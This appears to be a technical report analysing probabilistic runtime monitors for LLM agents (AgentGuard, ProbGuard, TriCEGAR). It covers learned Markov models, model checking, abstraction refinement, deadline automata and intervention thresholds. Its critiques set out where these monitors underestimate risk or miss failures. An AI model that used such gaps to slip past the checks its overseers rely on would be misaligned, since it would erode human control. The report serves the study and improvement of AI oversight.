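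This separation is useful when the agent's habits change. If a new prompt makes the agent run the tests 90% of the time, we can combine the old outcome figures with the new habits in the MDP and predict a risk of 12%, whereas the chain needs new logs. But the prediction assumes that the untested changes would have done as well as the tested ones if tested first. The agent may have skipped the tests on difficult changes, or when the test suite was already failing. In that case the 5% partly reflects which changes the agent chose to test, and we cannot tell how much from the log alone.

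An MDP also needs more data than a Markov chain. If an agent visits a state 100 times and divides its calls evenly among five tools, the chain has 100 observations for that state, but the MDP has only 20 for each tool.

### AgentGuard's model, built during the run

To use AgentGuard, the developer lists the states, actions and properties to check in a configuration file, then adds a logging call to the agent's code. Each time the agent uses a tool, the logging call puts one transition (state, action, next state) into a queue. A background thread takes transitions from the queue, updates the frequencies and periodically runs the model checker. It prints the results to the console and can run a user-supplied function when a result passes a threshold.

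RepairAgent, the program-repair agent in Koohestani's example, has 14 tools and a finite-state machine that divides its work into stages such as "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". AgentGuard can use these stages as its states, plus a final state each for a successful fix and a failed one. This saves work but makes the abstraction very coarse. An agent collecting information for the first time is in the same state as one that has already tried and discarded five hypotheses.

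Learning during the run makes the first estimates extreme. After one logged run in which each action occurred at most once in any state, every estimated transition probability is 1. If that run fixed its bug, the model gives success a probability of 1. Koohestani doesn't describe a minimum number of observations required before the results are used. The continual updates also take a lot of computation, because AgentGuard checks the whole model again each time. Koohestani lists incremental checking as future work.

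### From transition probabilities to a risk

The model checker turns these one-step probabilities into the probability of ever reaching a bad state. Let $B$ be the set of bad states and $x_s$ the probability of reaching $B$ from state $s$. In a Markov chain, these probabilities satisfy

$$x_s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } B,\\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to } B,\\ \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{s'} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

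The middle line is needed because of loops. A final state such as "stove off" leads only to itself, so the third line alone would reduce to $x=x$, which any number satisfies. A checker therefore first finds the states that cannot reach $B$ and sets their values to zero. The remaining equations then have exactly one solution.

A chain with three states shows how smoothing enters the result. The states are "working", "done" and "violation", and the last two are final. The log contains 30 steps from "working": the agent kept working after 27 of them and finished after 3. It never committed a violation. With $\alpha=1$ and three allowed successors, the smoothed probabilities are $28/33$ for continuing, $4/33$ for finishing and $1/33$ for a violation. The equation for "working" is

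$$x=\tfrac{28}{33}x+\tfrac{1}{33},$$

so $x=1/5$. The monitor reports a 20% risk of a violation from a log that contains none, while plain counting gives zero. The 27 steps on which the agent merely carried on cancel out, and the result depends only on how violations compare with finishes, here 1 to 4 after smoothing. Longer runs that finish just as often in total would not lower this figure, although they contain more evidence of safe behaviour.

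The same equations have a matrix form that shows why small errors grow. Let $Q$ contain the transition probabilities among the states where the run is still going, and let $b$ contain each such state's probability of moving directly to $B$. If every run eventually ends, $x=(I-Q)^{-1}b$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the matrix $(I-Q)^{-1}$ to calculate agents' reliability because its entries are the expected numbers of visits to each state before the run ends.

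In the stove chain from the beginning of this report, a run now at "cooking" spends on average 2.5 steps there, counting the current one, and 0.5 steps at "away". Half the steps from "away" lead to the hazard, so the risk is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, as before. An error in a one-step probability is therefore multiplied by roughly the number of times the run visits the state where that step starts. A state where the agent spends hundreds of steps needs a far more accurate estimate than one it visits once.

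PRISM is both a model checker and a language for describing models, and Volk and colleagues count the language among the de facto standards of the field. Storm is a separate model checker that also reads this language, which is why AgentGuard writes its MDP in the PRISM language but sends it to Storm. ProbGuard can calculate the risk for every abstract state in advance and look it up during the run, because its chain stays fixed after deployment.

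Storm can also handle *interval* MDPs, in which each transition probability is a range rather than a single number. A monitor could use an interval MDP to include the uncertainty of its estimates in the final risk. All three monitors instead give the checker a single number for each transition.

### Which way the bounds point

For an MDP, the equations also need a rule for choosing actions. For $P_{\min}$, the third line becomes

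$$x_s=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'},$$

and for $P_{\max}$, the minimum becomes a maximum. The checker takes the smallest solution that satisfies these equations, which matters again for loops.

Koohestani and colleagues compute two of the possible figures for TriCEGAR: $P_{\max}$ of success and $P_{\min}$ of failure. They describe such bounds as envelopes over the agent's possible tool choices and say that they can serve as "conservative risk indicators". But both figures assume the most favourable choices. The commit example makes the difference plain:

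| | Most favourable choices | The agent's logged habits | Least favourable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build breaks | $P_{\min}=0.05$ | 0.33 | $P_{\max}=0.75$ |
| Build holds | $P_{\max}=0.95$ | 0.67 | $P_{\min}=0.25$ |

TriCEGAR's queries return the values in the first column. These values describe an agent that always runs its tests, but the real agent skipped them in 40 of 100 cases. The last column gives the cautious values, $P_{\max}$ of failure and $P_{\min}$ of success.

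Computing the best case is appropriate when a planner will choose the actions. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) defines the "danger" of a state as $P_{\min}$ of reaching an unsafe one, which is the risk that remains even if every later decision is the safest available. TriCEGAR's agent, however, makes its own decisions and may not follow the policy that the checker's figure assumes.

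One proposed use is to warn the operator when $P_{\min}$ of failure exceeds a threshold. If the model is accurate, this avoids false alarms, since the agent's risk is at least that high whatever it does. But the risk may also be high when there is no warning. In the commit example, a threshold of 0.2 would produce no warning, although the agent breaks the build a third of the time.

Loops make the problem worse. Suppose the agent can also read a file when a change is ready, and reading always leaves it in the same abstract state. The lowest-risk policy is then to read files forever. It never commits anything, so it never breaks a build, and $P_{\min}$ of failure falls from 0.05 to 0. The same happens wherever the agent can loop without failing, and most agents have some harmless tool that they can call repeatedly. Plain counting makes these loops easy to find, because it assigns probability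 zero to any failure that the log has not yet recorded after such a call.

Counting an exhausted budget as a failure, which Koohestani and colleagues suggest as one option, helps only if the log contains a run that exhausted its budget immediately after reading a file in this state. The loop then has a small probability of failing on each pass, so an agent that reads forever will fail with probability 1. Without such a run, the loop's failure probability in the model remains zero. The developers could avoid this by including the remaining budget in the abstract state, but the model would then have many more states.

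The cautious pair, $P_{\min}$ of success and $P_{\max}$ of failure, can also be uninformative. The least favourable policy can read files forever, so the build never succeeds and $P_{\min}$ of success is 0. $P_{\max}$ of failure tends towards 1. For example, if some tool damages a file once in 100 uses and otherwise returns the agent to the same state, the worst policy calls it until the damage occurs, and the maximum is 1. When the bounds are 0 and 1, the operator learns nothing from them, because they hold for any risk.

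TriCEGAR could compute a better figure from data it already has. It counts how often the agent calls each tool in each state, so it could fix the policy to these frequencies and compute the risk on the resulting chain. For the commit example this gives 0.33, and adding the file-reading loop doesn't change the result as long as the agent always commits in the end. The figure would be wrong if the agent's tool choices changed, but a figure for the agent's usual behaviour is still closer to what an operator needs than one for behaviour the agent has never shown.

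Koohestani's RepairAgent example has the same gap. The agent follows a hypothesis with a code search 75% of the time and with a search for similar function calls 25% of the time. These percentages describe the agent's policy, and a $P_{\max}$ query does not use them, but Koohestani reads $P_{\max}$ as the likelihood of a fix. He also proposes stopping the agent when the minimum expected number of cycles to completion is very high, which he treats as a sign of loops. But the minimum is calculated for the quickest route, so it would be low even for an agent that keeps searching when it could write a fix. A third query computes the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix, which is 1 whenever the agent can go on searching indefinitely.

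Leaving out the agent's habits also weakens TriCEGAR's check for unusual runs. Koohestani and colleagues score a run by multiplying the probabilities of its transitions,

$$\Pr(\rho)=\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}P(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1}),$$

and treat a low score as a possible anomaly. Each factor measures how usual the outcome of a tool call was, but not how usual it was for the agent to make that call. Committing without tests costs a run very little if the build then breaks, since that is the normal result. Reading a file over and over costs nothing at all if the abstract state never changes, because each step contributes a factor of 1. Multiplying each factor by $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ would include the agent's choices.

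### Deadlines

Many safety rules set a time limit. One of the traffic laws in the ProbGuard paper requires a car that is critically close to a red light to stop within two time steps, and another gives a car 100 steps, or ten seconds, to stop after a yellow light appears. The general form is

$$\mathbf{G}(\varphi_s\Rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,K]}\,\varphi_t),$$

which means that whenever the trigger $\varphi_s$ holds, the response $\varphi_t$ must hold at that step or at one of the next $K$ steps. The predicates of the chain do not record how long ago the trigger occurred, so the chain alone cannot check this.

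ProbGuard adds the missing information with a small automaton, a machine that changes state according to fixed rules as it reads the run. It has a state "idle", countdown states from wait($K$) to wait(0), and a permanent state "viol" for a violation. The rules are as follows:

- In "idle", a trigger without an immediate response starts the countdown at wait($K$).
- In any countdown state, a response returns the automaton to "idle".
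- Without a response, wait($i$) moves to wait($i-1$), and wait(0) moves to "viol".

One countdown is enough even if the trigger occurs again while the automaton is waiting, because the oldest deadline expires first and a single response meets all open deadlines.

ProbGuard then combines the automaton with the Markov chain. Each state of the combined chain is a pair $(s,q)$ of an abstract state and a countdown state. Each step keeps its probability from the original chain, and the countdown state changes according to the automaton's rules. Checking the deadline then becomes an ordinary reachability problem, and the same linear equations give the probability of reaching "viol". The combined chain is larger, with up to $K+3$ copies of each abstract state, which is 5 for the red-light rule and 203 for a traffic-jam rule with $K=200$.

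For the red-light rule, where $K=2$, the countdown runs like this if the car is too close at step 0 and keeps moving:

| Step | Car stopped? | Automaton after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | wait(2) |
| 1 | No | wait(1) |
| 2 | No | wait(0) |
| 3 | No | viol |

The law allows a response at steps 0, 1 or 2, so a car still moving at step 2 has broken it. The automaton is still at wait(0) at that step, and if the car stops at step 3, the automaton returns to "idle" and records no violation. The definition therefore allows one step too many. Starting the countdown at wait($K-1$) would correct this for any $K$ of at least 1.

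One extra step makes almost no difference to a limit of 100, but it matters for a limit of 2. Suppose a moving car has a 50% chance of stopping at each step. Under the law, the risk of a violation just after the trigger is $0.5^2=25\%$. The automaton as written registers a violation only after a third step without a response, which lowers the computed risk to $0.5^3=12.5\%$. A safety threshold of 0.8 allows a risk of at most 20%, so the monitor would intervene under the law's definition but not under the automaton's.

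The countdown lets the predicted risk rise as time runs out. The automaton as written gives 12.5% at wait(2), 25% at wait(1) and 50% at wait(0). The stove chain could not show this rise because it has a single figure for "away".

But the clock affects only the deadline, not the car's behaviour. However long the car has been braking, its probability of stopping at the next step is the one the chain learned for the abstract state. A car that always needs exactly 40 steps to stop never breaks a limit of 100 steps. If "still moving" is a single abstract state, though, the learned probability of stopping is $1/40$ at each step, and the predicted risk of missing the deadline is about 8%. For a car that always needs 120 steps, and so always breaks the rule, the predicted risk is only about 43%. Predicates for speed would help, because they would put a car that has nearly stopped in a different abstract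 state from one that has just begun to brake.

The computed risk also depends on the length of the journey, because the query covers violations at all later traffic lights as well as the present one. If the chain has no final state and the car keeps meeting lights, even a tiny risk at each one makes the probability of an eventual violation 1. The ProbGuard paper allows for a query that covers only a fixed number of steps ahead. The choice of this horizon then affects how strict the monitor is, as the threshold does.

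## Refining the abstraction when a check fails

When the model checker computes a risk above the limit, the cause may be the agent or the abstraction. An invented log shows how the abstraction can be the cause. A file-handling agent completed 100 runs. In 50 of them it copied the user's folder and worked in the copy (state $A$), and in the other 50 it worked in the original (state $B$). Every run then reached the same abstract state, "task finished" ($X$), where the agent deleted the folder it had worked in. The deletion was harmless after $A$ but destroyed the user's files after $B$.

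| Path in the log | Runs |
|---|---|
| $A \to X \to$ good | 50 |
| $B \to X \to$ bad | 50 |

Half the steps out of $X$ lead to "bad", so a Markov chain built from this log's transition counts gives a risk of 50% at both $A$ and $B$, although none of the 50 runs from $A$ ended badly and all 50 from $B$ did. The chain averages two different situations because $X$ covers both. Refinement splits such a state in two, but it is difficult to find which state to split and on which variable.

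### The loop when a model of the system exists

Formal verification has a standard procedure for this, *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), set out by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. They start from the full description of a program or circuit, so they can work out every step it could take. The procedure is a loop:

1. Group the concrete states into abstract ones. Draw a transition from $s$ to $s'$ whenever at least one concrete state in $s$ can move to one in $s'$.
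2. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds there, it holds for the system, and the loop ends.
3. If it fails, take the checker's counterexample, such as a path to a bad state, and try to follow it in the original system.
4. If the system can follow the path, the error is real. If not, the counterexample is *spurious*. Split the abstract state at which the path breaks off, and check again.

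Step 1 draws an abstract transition for every transition the system can make, so every real run has a matching abstract path. The conclusion in step 2 is therefore sound, because if no abstract path reaches a bad state, no real run can. The abstract model may also contain paths that no real run follows, which is why a failed check needs steps 3 and 4.

Suppose we had a complete model of the file-handling agent and wanted to prove that a run from $A$ never ends badly. The abstract model contains the path $A\to X\to$ bad, so the check fails. In the complete model, the concrete states in $X$ that a run can reach from $A$ lead only to "good", so no concrete run follows this path to "bad". Splitting $X$ to separate those states from the rest removes the path, and the second check succeeds.

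Clarke and colleagues derive the first abstraction automatically from the program's control structure and keep later abstractions small. The conference version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), includes an experiment on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the design has up to $2^{500}$ states, far too many to check one by one.

### Counterexamples to a probability bound

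A single path is seldom enough to show that a probability bound is violated. In the stove chain, the risk at "cooking" is 0.25, but the most likely path to the hazard, in which the agent leaves at the next step and then stays away too long, has a probability of only 0.1. We need the six most likely paths to show that the risk exceeds 0.2, and the 36 most likely to show that it exceeds 0.24. The chain also violates the requirement that the risk be strictly below 0.25, but no finite set of paths can prove this violation.

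Han and Katoen proposed such sets of paths as counterexamples for Markov chains in 2007. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) object that the sets can be too large to explain anything, and that for some properties no finite set exists. They also reject a proposal by Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, among others, to use a Markov chain as the counterexample to a property of an MDP, because some violated properties have no such counterexample. They instead use a small MDP that the abstract model can simulate and that violates the property. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, but a simple algorithm quickly finds one from which nothing can be removed.

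Probabilities also complicate step 1. If two grouped states have different transition probabilities, the abstract model must represent both. Chadha and Viswanathan keep them as separate choices. In the file example, $X$ would have one choice that always leads to "good" and another that always leads to "bad". A checker that assumes the worst choice gives a risk of 1 at $A$. This is far too high, but the worst-case risk in the abstract model is never below the true risk, so an upper bound that holds for the abstract model also holds for the system.

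Other methods use games to preserve soundness. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2005) models planning as a game against an opponent. Its abstraction gives the planner fewer moves and the opponent more, so a plan that works in the abstract game also works in the real one. It never groups states with random outcomes. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) have one player make the system's choices and the other make the choices that the abstraction introduced. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the risk, and the gap between them shows whether the abstraction needs refining.

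A Markov chain learned by counting does none of this. It replaces the separate possibilities with their average:

| | Risk at $A$ | Risk at $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of logged runs that ended badly | 0 | 1 |
| Abstract model with separate choices | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Abstract model with counted averages | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is too high at $A$ and too low at $B$, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A learned chain can therefore pass a check that the agent would fail.

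### LAR: refinement from logs alone

Wang and colleagues adapted the loop to systems for which they had logs but no model. Their running example is the crowds protocol, in which web users pass messages among themselves so that an eavesdropper cannot tell who wrote them. The log has 32 variables, one of which counts how often the eavesdropper has observed the true sender. The requirement is that this counter exceeds 1 with a probability of at most 0.2. LAR proceeds as follows:

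1. Take the first predicates from the property. Here there is only one, "the counter exceeds 1".
2. Abstract the traces and learn a Markov chain from them, for example with AALERGIA, the state-merging algorithm described earlier.
3. Check the chain with PRISM. If it meets the bound, report the property as verified and supply the chain as evidence.
4. If it does not, find the smallest set of paths to the bad state whose total probability exceeds the bound.
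5. Run the system again and count how many runs follow one of these paths. If they are frequent enough, report a real violation.
6. If they are not, find the transition whose probability in the chain exceeds its frequency in the log by the most.
7. Train a classifier to distinguish the concrete states that made this transition from those that did not. Add its decision rule as a new predicate and return to step 2.

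Step 5 replaces the attempt to follow a path in the original program. LAR cannot calculate the real probability of the counterexample, so it estimates from samples whether that probability is above the bound $r$. It uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, which decides after each run whether it has enough evidence to stop. The test compares two candidate values, $p_1=r+\delta$ and $p_0=r-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a chosen margin. If $d$ of the first $n$ runs followed the counterexample, the ratio is

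$$\frac{p_1^{\,d}(1-p_1)^{n-d}}{p_0^{\,d}(1-p_0)^{n-d}}.$$

LAR accepts the counterexample as real when the ratio rises to $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and rejects it as spurious when the ratio falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit the probabilities of the two possible errors. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ to 0.05, so the two thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

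With a bound of 0.3, each run multiplies the ratio by $0.35/0.25=1.4$ if it follows the counterexample and by $0.65/0.75\approx0.87$ if it does not. LAR classifies the counterexample as spurious after 21 runs if none of them follow it, and accepts it after nine if all of them do.

Tighter bounds require many more test runs. For a bound of 1%, the margin must be smaller than 1%, and with $\delta=0.5\%$ the test needs 292 runs without a match to classify a counterexample as spurious. These runs take time and money, and any run that matches a counterexample ends in the accident that the monitor is supposed to prevent. The developers would therefore need a sandbox. Wang and colleagues used a simulator for the water plant because of safety concerns.

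The error limits are also weaker than they look. In the running example, LAR counts the initial traces along with the new ones, although it learned the chain, and hence the counterexample, from those initial traces. The 5% limits apply to each test separately, and one of the water-plant experiments took 20 rounds. If each test had an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong verdict in 20 tests would be 64%.

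### How LAR chooses a new predicate

In step 6 of the running example, the chain gives a probability of 0.998 that a low counter stays low, while the frequency in the log is 0.997. No other transition's probability exceeds its logged frequency by as much, so LAR chooses this one. It then sorts the concrete states with a low counter by whether the counter stayed low afterwards.

The classifier is a linear *support vector machine*, which searches for a weighted sum of the variables that is above a cutoff for one group of states and below it for the other. LAR then reduces the rule to as few variables as possible. In the example, the resulting predicate is $new < runCount$, where $runCount$ is the number of protocol runs still to come and $new$ is 1 if another is about to start. It separates the last run from the earlier ones and gives the chain the harmless final state it had lacked.

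LAR accepts a classifier that labels at least 80% of the states correctly. This high threshold is reasonable for the deterministic systems Wang and colleagues have in mind, but less so for language models. After a commit without a test run, the build broke in 75% of cases. If no other logged variable helps predict which of these commits break the build, no classifier can be more than 75% accurate, so LAR tries other transitions and, if none works, stops without a verdict. The same threshold is far too lenient for rare transitions. If only 2% of the states in a group make the transition, a classifier that finds none of them is still right 98% of the time.

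The file example shows a further weakness in how step 6 chooses a transition. Suppose the bound is 0.2. The chain contains two paths to "bad", one from $A$ and one from $B$, each with probability 0.25, so either alone is a smallest counterexample. If LAR picks the path from $A$, no run matches it, and LAR correctly classifies the path as spurious. It then searches for a transition that is more probable in the chain than in the log, but there isn't one. The step from $X$ to "bad" has probability 0.5 in both.

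Here the path has an inflated probability although none of its transitions does, whereas Wang and colleagues argue that such a path must contain at least one transition with an inflated probability. The figure of 0.5 is correct for all runs through $X$ taken together, but wrong for those that came from $A$. AALERGIA could in principle keep the two histories of $X$ apart, but with 50 runs of each its tolerance is about 1.37, so it merges them, just as it would merge the two kinds of commit.

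LAR might still reach the right split, because it moves on to the next transition in its ranking whenever the classifier fails. The classifier would succeed immediately at the transition from $X$ to "bad" if the log recorded which folder the agent was using, but the ranking doesn't favor trying that transition first.

### How well LAR's models matched the truth

Wang and colleagues tested LAR on the 13 configurations mentioned earlier, from three standard benchmarks and the water plant. The plant simulator combined a Python translation of the real control software with equations for the water, and the property to check was the raw water tank running too low. PRISM could calculate the true probability for the benchmarks, but for the plant, Wang and colleagues estimated it from long simulations, such as a simulated week.

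Each bound was 20% above the true probability, and LAR verified the property every time, usually within minutes. The two competing learning algorithms, which used no refinement, failed on about half the systems. The table shows some of the results. Its fourth column shows what AALERGIA learned from about five times as many traces with the same predicates.

| System and configuration | True probability | LAR's chain | Same predicates, more traces | States in LAR's chain |
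|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds protocol, 1 | 0.146 | 0.155 | 0.156 | 6 |
| Crowds protocol, 3 | 0.092 | 0.066 | 0.082 | 6 |
| Redundant NAND circuit, 3 | 0.270 | 0.146 | 0.229 | 6 |
| Water plant, 1 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 274 |
| Water plant, 2 | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.189 | 930 |
| Water plant, 3 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.300 | 974 |

LAR did considerably better than the competing algorithms on the water plant, where they produced no useful model. It found predicates that reduced the decimal readings to a few hundred states, and its estimates were close to the true value in two of the three configurations. Its advantage was smaller on the benchmarks. One competitor, a genetic algorithm, produced a probability other than 1 in only four configurations, but in three of those it was closer to the true value than LAR, helped by variables that Wang and colleagues had selected by hand.

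Every property tested in these experiments was true, so the results show that LAR can confirm a true property but not that it can detect a false one. This matters because LAR underestimated eight of the 15 probabilities it learned. For the third water-plant configuration, the learned chain would also pass a bound of 0.25, although the tank runs too low in a third of cases.

The loop does not guard against such errors, because it tests a chain against the real system only if the chain's risk is above the bound. A chain that underestimates the risk can pass at step 3 before LAR has compared it with any new runs. Refinement stops at the first chain that passes, so it may stop only because an estimate happens to be too low. Wang and colleagues prove that a pass is correct, but only for an unlimited number of traces.

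A runtime monitor also needs a more accurate risk estimate than LAR is designed to provide. LAR refines the chain only until it can determine whether the risk is below the bound. For the second water-plant configuration, where the true risk is 0.139, a bound of 0.167 leads to an estimate of 0.141. With a looser bound of 0.556, LAR stops earlier and the estimate is 0.423. Wang and colleagues regard the coarser chain as an advantage because it is easier to understand and still proves the property. But a monitor that displays the estimate, or compares it with a different threshold, would be using a figure about three times the true risk.

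Anyone who can run the system again could also use statistical model checking and apply the sequential test directly to the requirement. This is simpler for a one-off safety check and avoids the errors of the learned chain, but a runtime monitor still needs the chain. Wang and colleagues leave the comparison with learning a chain to later work.

### Searching the system for missing behaviour

LAR removes behaviour from the model that the system doesn't have. Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]*, instead look for system behaviour that is missing from the model. They learn an automaton without probabilities from a program's traces, then use the program's source code to find what the traces missed.

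A model checker tests one condition for each state of the automaton against the program's code. The condition is that if the program's latest observation matches a transition into the state, its next observation must match a transition out of it. If a condition fails, the checker returns a step that the automaton does not allow. The method adds this step to the traces and learns the automaton again. Once all the conditions hold, the automaton provably accepts every trace the program can produce.

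The check begins from any state that fits the condition, including some that the program can never reach, so it may find spurious steps. A second check tests whether the program can reach the state. If that check is inconclusive, Jeppu and colleagues keep the step. The automaton may then allow behaviours that the program doesn't have, but it still contains every real one, the property that makes classical CEGAR sound. The experiments use C code generated from 28 example models for Simulink Stateflow, a tool for designing control logic, and start from 50 random traces of 50 steps each.

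This could partly work for an AI agent. Developers have the source code of the agent's tools, so they could check that the model includes every result the delete tool can return. They cannot check the language model's possible actions in the same way. The method also provides no probabilities, so it could add a missing transition to a Markov model but not estimate how often the agent takes it.

### TriCEGAR's planned loop

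Koohestani and colleagues designed a refinement loop for agents but had not implemented it when they published the paper on 30 January 2026. The abstract and list of contributions mention refinement with counterexamples, but the main text leaves it to future research, and a note on implementation status lists it as ongoing work. The prototype periodically rebuilds its model to include newer traces, but it does not use failed checks to guide the rebuilding.

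The design links the predicate tree and the MDP to a *trie*, a prefix tree of the abstract traces observed so far. Each abstract state has a list of the places in the trie where it occurs, so the monitor can retrieve the original snapshots for any state it wants to split. The planned loop works as follows:

1. Build the MDP from the current tree and log, and check the property. If it holds, report "verified (under abstraction)".
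2. Otherwise take the checker's counterexample and look it up in the trie.
3. If a logged trace matches, report a real counterexample.
4. If none does, treat it as spurious. Find the earliest point at which it departs from the logged traces, and collect the snapshots in the responsible leaf of the tree.
5. Split that leaf on the predicate with the highest information gain about the next tool call, leaving out variables already used on that branch. Rebuild the MDP and check again.

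The loop also stops if no split has enough gain, or if it reaches a limit on the tree's depth, the number of leaves or the number of rounds.

The test uses the trie instead of fresh runs like LAR's. A lookup takes little computation and avoids new accidents, but it cannot measure how probable a counterexample is. Its result also depends on whether it checks single transitions or complete paths. Koohestani and colleagues say that a counterexample is unsupported if it includes an abstract transition with no evidence in the trie. But TriCEGAR builds its MDP from raw counts, so every transition in the model comes from at least one logged step, and a lookup of single transitions would always find support. In the file example, the log contains both $A\to X$ and $X\to$ bad, but not the complete path $A\to X\to$ bad.

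The trie must therefore compare whole paths, including their abstract states. The main text describes a trie of states and actions, which would work, but the appendix defines one that contains only tool calls. If the agent uses the same tools in the copied folder as in the original, that trie would match $A\to X\to$ bad with the runs from $B$ and wrongly report the counterexample as real.

Comparing whole paths creates a different problem when runs are long. An agent that faces ten two-way branches can follow 1,024 paths, so a log of 100 runs lacks at least 90% of them. The lookup would treat every missing path as spurious, including those the agent will eventually follow. For a safety monitor this is the more dangerous mistake, since it may dismiss a failure just because the failure has not happened yet. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and intend the lookup only to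 guide refinement, not to prove that a path is impossible.

A successful lookup can also mislead. Suppose failures may occur in at most 10% of runs, the model predicts 15%, and one logged run in 100 failed. The lookup finds the failed run and reports a real counterexample, even though one failure in 100 runs is compatible with the limit. Checking a probability bound requires evidence about the total probability of a set of paths. Koohestani and colleagues plan to follow the work of Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) on probabilistic counterexamples, identifying the abstract states and transitions that contribute most to the excess probability and refining those.

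### Splitting the state in the file example

Once a loop has found that $A\to X\to$ bad is unsupported, it has to split $X$, and for that the snapshots at $X$ must contain a variable that differs between the two kinds of run. The path of the working folder would do, or a flag that records whether the agent made a copy. After a split on that flag, the estimated risk is 0 at $A$ and 1 at $B$, as in the log. (How far 50 harmless runs justify an estimate of zero is a separate question.)

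If the snapshots at $X$ record only that the task is finished and how many steps it took, there may be no predicate that separates the runs that came through $A$ from those that came through $B$. The trace shows this one step earlier, but the tree tests one snapshot at a time and cannot use that step. Developers can solve this by carrying the flag forward into later snapshots. They could also use ALERGIA, which would keep the two histories of $X$ separate, as it did with the commits, because their observed frequencies differ by 1 and its tolerance for two groups of 50 is about 0.38 at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

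Even with the flag in the log, TriCEGAR's planned loop would not split $X$. The agent's next tool call in $X$ is "delete folder" in all 100 runs, so every information gain is zero, as it was for the commits. The loop would stop with the spurious counterexample still in the model. LAR's classifier would find the flag, because it labels each snapshot by the abstract state that came next rather than by the tool the agent called. TriCEGAR could use the same labels without altering the rest of the loop.

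### What a passed check implies about the log

In the appendix, Koohestani and colleagues claim only that if a property holds on the model, then "all observed traces satisfy" it. They reason that the abstract model contains all the behaviour in the log, much as in classical CEGAR.

The claim is correct for properties of the form "the agent never reaches a bad state". Each logged step gives the model a transition with a positive probability, so every logged run is a path in the model. If the model has no path to a bad state, no logged run reached one. This requires the developers to label an abstract state as bad if any of its snapshots is bad. But the guarantee has little practical value, because searching the log for bad states would establish the same thing without a model.

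The claim fails for probability bounds. Suppose the requirement is a risk of at most 0.6 from $B$. The model gives a risk of 0.5, so the check passes, even though all 50 logged runs from $B$ ended badly. $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are equal here because the agent uses only one tool in each of these states.

A weaker claim about probabilities does hold, for the log as a whole. Suppose that every logged run continues until it reaches a final state, and that the model uses raw counts. Let $n_s$ be the number of logged visits to state $s$, and $i_s$ the number of runs that started there. Each visit is either the start of a run or follows a step from another visit, so

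$$n_{s'} = i_{s'} + \sum_s n_s\,P(s,s').$$

For the same number of runs with the same starting states, the expected visit counts in the Markov chain satisfy the same equations as the logged counts, and these equations have only one solution. The chain therefore predicts exactly the share of bad endings in the log, however coarse the abstraction. In the file example, both figures are 50%. For an MDP, $P_{\max}$ of failure, averaged over the logged starting states, is at least as high as this share, so if it meets an upper bound, the share does too.

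This result also means that a refinement loop that checks only the risk of a whole run cannot detect that the abstraction is too coarse if the chain is counted from complete runs, because that risk always agrees with the log. The errors appear in the predicted risks from particular states, which a runtime monitor uses. A more useful trigger would compare the predicted risk at each abstract state with the share of logged runs through that state that ended badly. In the file example, the predicted risk is 0.5 at both $A$ and $B$, but the logged shares are 0 at $A$ and 1 at $B$. The two figures agree at $X$, although $X$ is the state that needs splitting, so the loop would have to search forward from the states where the predictions are wrong.

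## Acting on the predicted risk: warnings, re-prompting, halting and shields

At each step of a run, a monitor uses its risk estimate to decide whether to intervene. ProbGuard finds the current abstract state $s$ and looks up $P_{safe}(s)$, the probability that a run now in $s$ never becomes unsafe. It intervenes if this probability is below the safety threshold $\theta$.

ProbGuard can look up $P_{safe}$ quickly in a table computed in advance, because the value depends only on the abstract state and, if the rule has a deadline, the countdown. Without the table, running the model checker would delay each decision by about 430 milliseconds, according to the ProbGuard paper. AgentGuard and TriCEGAR would have to recompute such a table whenever new data changed their models.

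### What the threshold selects

With a fixed table, choosing $\theta$ amounts to choosing the abstract states in which the monitor intervenes. In the stove chain, $P_{safe}$ is 0.75 at "cooking" and 0.375 at "away", so only three different monitors are possible. For runs that start at "cooking", they compare as follows:

| Threshold $\theta$ | Intervenes at | Runs interrupted | Share of these that would have reached the hazard |
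|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 or less | Nowhere | 0% | – |
| Above 0.375, up to 0.75 | Away | 40% | 62.5% |
| Above 0.75 | Cooking and away | 100% | 25% |

Every run that reaches the hazard passes through "away" first, so a monitor with $\theta=0.5$ catches all of them, provided its response takes effect before the next step. With $\theta=0.8$, the monitor interrupts every run while the agent is in the kitchen. This prevents no additional accidents, because $P_{safe}$ is calculated as if nobody intervenes later, whereas the monitor will check again at the next step. Intervening earlier helps when the response needs time to work, as braking does.

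### Alerts, halts and steering

ProbGuard leaves the choice of response to the developers. They can halt the agent, ask a person to approve the next step, or call a planner that steers the run towards safer states. For the simulated cars, ProbGuard influences the planner of Apollo, driving software that contains no language model. For the household agents it has a "stop" mode, which ends the run, and a "reflect" mode, which adds an alert to the prompt and completed far more tasks at the same threshold. The alert has three fields:

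- the safety rule at stake;
- the current abstract state;
- the evidence, meaning the transition that makes the state dangerous and the probability from the model.

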